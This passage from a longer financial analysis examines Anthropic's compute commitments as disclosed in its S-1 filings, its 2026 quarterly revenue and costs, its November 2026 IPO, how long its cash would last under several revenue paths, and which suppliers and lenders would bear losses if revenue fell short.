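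Forlini added $417 billion of contracts to an estimated $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Forlini's signing date for the $417 billion, 31 December 2025, is doubtful. The filing shows only $104.8 billion of purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started on that day, even if none of them overlap. Anthropic also didn't sign its large contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX until the following spring.

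31 December is most likely the date of a balance sheet. Companies list important contracts signed after the end of their financial year in a note to the accounts, and a reader could easily mistake the balance sheet date for the date of signing. Forlini's account of Anthropic Direct has a similar problem, because it dates the first agreements to around 30 September 2026, which is also the end of an accounting period, although Anthropic had leased the Kentucky building in July. The $417 billion figure is probably real, but Anthropic must have agreed to most of it during 2026.

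Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, came closer to the eventual total. Adding the three main figures in the first S-1 gives a similar result:

$265.6 billion + $321.4 billion + $245 billion = $832 billion

Global Data Center Hub warns against this sum because the filing's measures overlap. Accountants treat a cloud contract as a lease if it reserves particular machines for one customer, so the same contract can appear both in a list of commitments to cloud companies and in the total for leases. Contracts also change between reporting dates. The minimum for Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first S-1 and its amendment.

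The $900.9 billion total is the best figure because Anthropic calculated it and could remove the overlaps. It may still leave out a lot of likely spending. Anthropic kept the TPU estimate of $125–150 billion out of its table of obligations. If the $900.9 billion also excludes that estimate, planned spending is above $1 trillion.

The total probably leaves out most of the SpaceX agreements as well. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic first expected to pay by September 2027, Cape Fear Advisors assigns about $45.8 billion to longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion to the uncertain ones:

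$69.8 billion − $45.8 billion − $4.3 billion = $19.7 billion

The remainder is presumably for SpaceX. At the full price, Anthropic would owe SpaceX about $22 billion between October 2026 and the earliest dates it could leave, though it would owe somewhat less while SpaceX is still delivering the second batch of capacity. This suggests that Anthropic counted only the payments it can't avoid, and that the total excludes about $100 billion of possible payments to SpaceX.

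### Where Texas and New York appear in the filing

The filing spreads the Texas and New York project across several entries, and none of the totals that analysts have taken from the filing is for that project alone. The filing names a Fluidstack subsidiary as a supplier and mentions the first Anthropic Direct facility, which was probably Lake Mariner. The five-year equipment leases include the TPUs for these sites, along with many that Anthropic will install elsewhere.

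The $50.2 billion of leases that had not started at the end of 2025 looks like the original project, though the match may be a coincidence. Anthropic had announced its $50 billion investment seven weeks earlier, and its cloud contracts would mostly have counted as purchase commitments rather than leases. But Fluidstack had agreed to pay its landlords $27.0 billion for the four sites it had leased by then, so the buildings could explain the whole figure only if Anthropic pays Fluidstack nearly twice as much. Leases on chips could make up the difference, but Apollo and Broadcom did not announce the financing for those chips until June 2026.

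## Whether revenue can cover the commitments

Anthropic has to order computing power long before it knows how much its customers will want. It typically arranges capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and new buildings take longer. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away or rent extra machines at a high price. If it orders too much, it pays for idle machines, because many of its contracts are take-or-pay or set a minimum.

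Suppose an AI company has revenue of $50 billion and expects it to double in each of the next two years, then level off. It signs take-or-pay contracts for compute worth 60% of the revenue it expects each year. The growth then comes one year late. Leaving out staff and other costs, the results in billions of dollars are:

| Year | Planned revenue | Actual revenue | Compute payments | Planned surplus | Actual surplus |
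|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 40 | −10 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 120 | 80 | −20 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 80 |

By the fourth year the company is as profitable as it had planned, but it has to find $30 billion to get through the second and third. The faster a company plans to grow, the more a delay hurts. After a delay of one year,

compute payments ÷ actual revenue = planned compute share × planned growth factor

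In the example, the ratio of compute costs to revenue is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so compute costs exceed revenue by 20%. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs were 58% of its revenue. At that share, a one-year delay pushes compute costs above revenue if the company had planned to grow by more than about 72% a year.

### From fear of buying too much to a shortage

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke about this danger soon after the $50 billion announcement. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said that some AI companies were taking too much risk. In February 2026, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that a company that bought compute expecting its revenue to grow tenfold each year could go bankrupt if its forecast was off by a year. If such a company had planned to spend 58% of its revenue on compute, its compute bill would be 5.8 times its actual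 revenue, by the formula above.

By October, Anthropic had told investors in its S-1 that it had underestimated its compute needs. Its annualised revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI, and Parekh puts it at over $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic had too few machines to meet that demand and had to rent more from SpaceX at short notice.

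Anthropic's approach may have changed less than these statements suggest. At the end of 2025, its purchase commitments and leases that hadn't yet started came to about 12 times its annualised revenue. The November 2026 total of $900.9 billion is about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The two totals don't cover exactly the same things, but the commitments seem to have grown roughly in line with revenue. But if 10% of them proved unnecessary, Anthropic would now waste $90 billion, compared with about $10 billion a year earlier.

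### Revenue and compute costs in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* puts that at 55% of revenue, down from 201% in the first half of 2025.

The S-1 amendment of 2 November added third-quarter figures. The table combines figures that Rijo and Cape Fear Advisors took from the amendment. The first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction.

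| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | About 70% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after growing by 144% in the second. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

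Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for a program that matches employees' donations. The donation charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The short-term compute is more worrying because Anthropic spent cash on it, but the company expects to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity, though it hasn't said how much cheaper. If the same machines had cost a third less, compute would have been 48% of revenue, the same as in the second quarter. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TechCrunch considered the weaker margin more likely to be temporary than lasting.

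Third-quarter results also cast some doubt on Anthropic's claim that demand always exceeds its capacity. Its compute spending rose 77%, much faster than its revenue. Higher prices for short-term machines explain part of the gap, and Anthropic may have used many of the new machines for research. But if customers had been waiting for all the capacity it could add, revenue would probably have risen faster.

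### Why the accounts show an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, almost five times its revenue. In the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose investors lend a company $10 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth $10 billion. If the company's value triples, those shares are worth $30 billion. Accounting rules can require the company to record the extra $20 billion as a loss, even though it pays out no cash, because it now owes the investors something more valuable.

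The Culled Criterion attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss to changes in the value of notes and similar agreements. Anthropic's operating loss was only $693 million. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter also came from the notes.

These losses grew because investors valued Anthropic more highly, so they are not a sign that the business was failing. They do reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the notes become shares. But they barely affect Anthropic's ability to pay its suppliers. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion.

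### The share sale

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. US stock indexes hit seven-month lows as Anthropic made its debut (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

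The sale initially raised $81.3 billion. That broke the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. The banks running the sale then bought all the extra shares they had an option on. Anthropic (2026) gave the final figures when the sale closed on 20 November:

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount at $83 a share |
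|---|---|---|
| Sold to the public by Anthropic | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion |
| Sold to the public by existing shareholders | 24 million | $2.0 billion |
| Sold privately to seven technology companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |

Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion, before the banks' fees and other expenses. This is 13% of its $900.9 billion in commitments, but it would cover the first 17 months of payments if they were spread evenly within each period of Anthropic's timetable.

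The new shareholders will have little say over how much compute Anthropic orders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. The seven technology companies bought non-voting shares.

### How long the money would last

According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due between October 2026 and September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculated two revenue paths for the same period. On the faster path, revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter. The slower path matches a growth rate that falls each quarter to about a third of the previous quarter's, as it did in the third quarter.

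| Revenue path | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Left after commitments |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | $67.8 billion | −$2.9 billion |
| Slower growth | $81.7 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Growth of 47% a quarter | $193.6 billion | $122.9 billion |

Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other bills. In the third quarter, its operating expenses without compute, stock-based pay and the donation charge were about $4.5 billion, a rate of $18 billion a year. With these costs included, Anthropic would spend about $7 billion more than it earned, even on the slower path. It could easily afford that, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before the share sale.

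The payments get harder to cover after September 2027, when they average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its present level throughout, the total for October 2026 to December 2030 would be roughly:

$288 billion of revenue − $452 billion of commitments − $77 billion of other costs = −$241 billion

With the money from the share sale, Anthropic has about $264 billion available. Even with no growth, it could just about pay its bills until the end of 2030. If revenue fell by half, the money would run out around autumn 2029.

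Both calculations are rough, because they assume that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its minimums, that its other costs stay flat and that it can draw on its whole credit line. They also leave out the roughly $449 billion due after 2030. But about a quarter of the commitments depend on conditions or can already be terminated, so a struggling Anthropic might not have to pay everything. Anthropic is very unlikely to run out of money in the next year or two, but with flat revenue it would use up nearly all of its reserves by 2030 and still owe hundreds of billions of dollars.

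To pay for $117 billion of compute a year from revenue instead, Anthropic would need about $202 billion of annual revenue at the third quarter's ratio of compute spending to revenue. Parekh reports that Anthropic projects $190–200 billion for 2028, almost three times its present rate. If that projection is right, revenue would roughly cover the compute, but Anthropic could order little more unless it also earned more revenue per dollar of compute.

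### The case for building fast

Vaughan, writing for the news site The Information, argues that every server Anthropic can switch on sooner might be extremely profitable. According to Parekh's summary of Vaughan's analysis, if Anthropic used River Bend, the 245 MW site in Louisiana, entirely for inference, each month of earlier operation could bring in $1.3 billion or more. Renting the chips from a cloud company at long-term rates might cost about $200 million a month, leaving a gross margin of about 85%.

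This implies $6.50 of revenue for every dollar of compute, but Anthropic as a whole earned a little over $2 in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. The ratio is lower mainly because most of its compute doesn't directly produce revenue. Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training as on inference in 2026. If a third of its compute serves customers and brings in $6.50 per dollar, the average is about $2.20, fairly close to the actual figures.

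The estimate for River Bend is therefore plausible for machines that serve paying customers, but too high for an average machine. It also assumes that enough customers are waiting. If they are, the three-month delay to CB5, the last of the Lake Mariner buildings, would cost Anthropic about $2.7 billion in revenue at the same rate, roughly 40 times what TeraWulf loses in rent.

Anthropic can also point out that the customers it had in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much a year later. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000. The five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and none supplied more than 10%, so losing any one of them would not be a disaster.

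Lenders have so far been willing to finance fast building. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's first data centers and chips, much of it before its revenue soared. If those loans perform well, more lenders should be willing to make such deals, and later ones should be cheaper. But the first lenders relied heavily on guarantees from Google and Broadcom, so their willingness to lend is weaker evidence about Anthropic's future than it first appears.

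### Customers who can leave

Anthropic has long contracts with its suppliers but not with most of its customers. Usage-based fees made up about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

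As of June 2026, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. That is 15% of what Anthropic must pay by September 2027. The company is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to businesses that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years.

Defenders of the strategy can reply that customers who are free to leave have been spending much more. Moving to another AI provider also takes some work, since companies build their software and habits around a particular model. But customers can stay and use a rival's offer to demand a lower price. If Anthropic had charged 30% less in the third quarter for the same usage, compute would have cost 83% of its revenue instead of 58%.

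Anthropic may also lose some revenue by enforcing its usage policy. The company estimates that customers who violated the policy accounted for 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion.

### Suppliers who are also investors and customers

All seven companies that bought shares privately in November supply the AI industry: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Several of them sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic. Critics call such arrangements circular. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in an AI company, and the AI company spends the money on that chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $1 billion even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

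Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, rent it computing capacity, use its models and compete with it. They also run online marketplaces through which Anthropic made 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026. Forlini reports that Anthropic has warned that these suppliers could learn about its business and use that knowledge to compete against it.

The circular financing is large but cannot pay for most of what Anthropic has ordered. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Adding the $26 billion private share sale brings the total to $103 billion, or about 11% of the commitments. Customers or other investors would have to provide the rest.

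Investments in Anthropic don't inflate its revenue, because money from selling shares or borrowing doesn't count as revenue. Purchases by its investors do count, but they probably make up a minority of sales, since no customer accounts for more than 10%. Marketplace sales go mostly to businesses other than the investors. The circular deals therefore make it harder to judge the suppliers' sales than Anthropic's.

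They do make the companies more dependent on one another. If Anthropic's growth stopped, a supplier such as Google would lose sales and see its investment fall in value just when Anthropic might need more money from it.

### Power contracts that outlast the chips

If demand weakens, Anthropic can decline to renew its five-year chip leases, but it will still owe rent and fixed power charges under contracts that last up to 20 years.

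Payments after 2030 average about $30 billion a year, less than half of Anthropic's revenue at its present rate, so the amounts are more manageable than the length of the contracts suggests. A building with a large power connection may also become more valuable if such connections remain scarce, and Anthropic might be able to find another tenant for it. Finding one would be hardest in a general slump, when other AI companies would also be trying to get rid of space.

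### Whether Anthropic is part of a bubble

Anthropic had too little capacity for much of 2026 and paid extra to get more. Its situation that year therefore does not fit well with the usual argument that AI is a bubble because companies are building for customers who may never come.

A better argument is that the customers exist but won't keep increasing their spending. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the slower growth of the third quarter the biggest open question about the company. Anthropic will easily pay for its compute if growth remains exponential, but it could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, is close to saturation.

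Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion increase in the second. Cape Fear Advisors found that this was the first quarter on record in which the increase had shrunk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had temporarily fallen behind those of OpenAI and others, and that growth will probably pick up in the fourth quarter.

A temporary setback is plausible, but it also shows how quickly customers respond when a rival has a better model. Anthropic could misjudge its own market share even if total demand for AI grows as it expects. In that case, others could still use its chips and buildings, and the losses would be smaller than in a general collapse in demand.

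### Who would bear a shortfall

If revenue fell short, Anthropic's shareholders would lose first, because their shares would drop long before the company missed a payment. At $83 a share, the company was valued at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect much more growth. The money investors supplied in November also protects Anthropic's creditors, since the company can pay them from its cash reserves for years.

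Before defaulting, Anthropic would probably cut whatever spending it could. Ending the SpaceX agreements, which requires 90 days' notice, would save about $37 billion a year at full price. Anthropic could also refuse Microsoft capacity that arrives late and let conditional deals lapse. These cuts would hurt its suppliers even if it paid everything it owed. Nscale, for example, relies on Anthropic's contract to raise money.

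If Anthropic still couldn't pay, Fluidstack would probably soon default on its rent, and the landlords and their lenders would turn to Google. Google's guarantees for the three likely sites in New York and Texas and for River Bend total as much as $13 billion. Google would probably be hurt more by losing Anthropic as a cloud customer, since that contract is worth at least $121.3 billion.

Broadcom has promised more than Google and has fewer uses for the equipment. It already protects $30 billion of the debt on Anthropic's first TPUs. On 26 October 2026, a group including Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone announced a second, larger deal. According to Dina, a new company will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, and Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults.

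If Anthropic still owed $60 billion under the protected parts of the two deals and the racks sold for half of that, Broadcom might have to pay as much as $30 billion. It would also be losing one of its largest customers and much of the value of its Anthropic shares.

The landlords and the investors in the $4.5 billion of junior debt would bear the losses that Google and Broadcom had not guaranteed.
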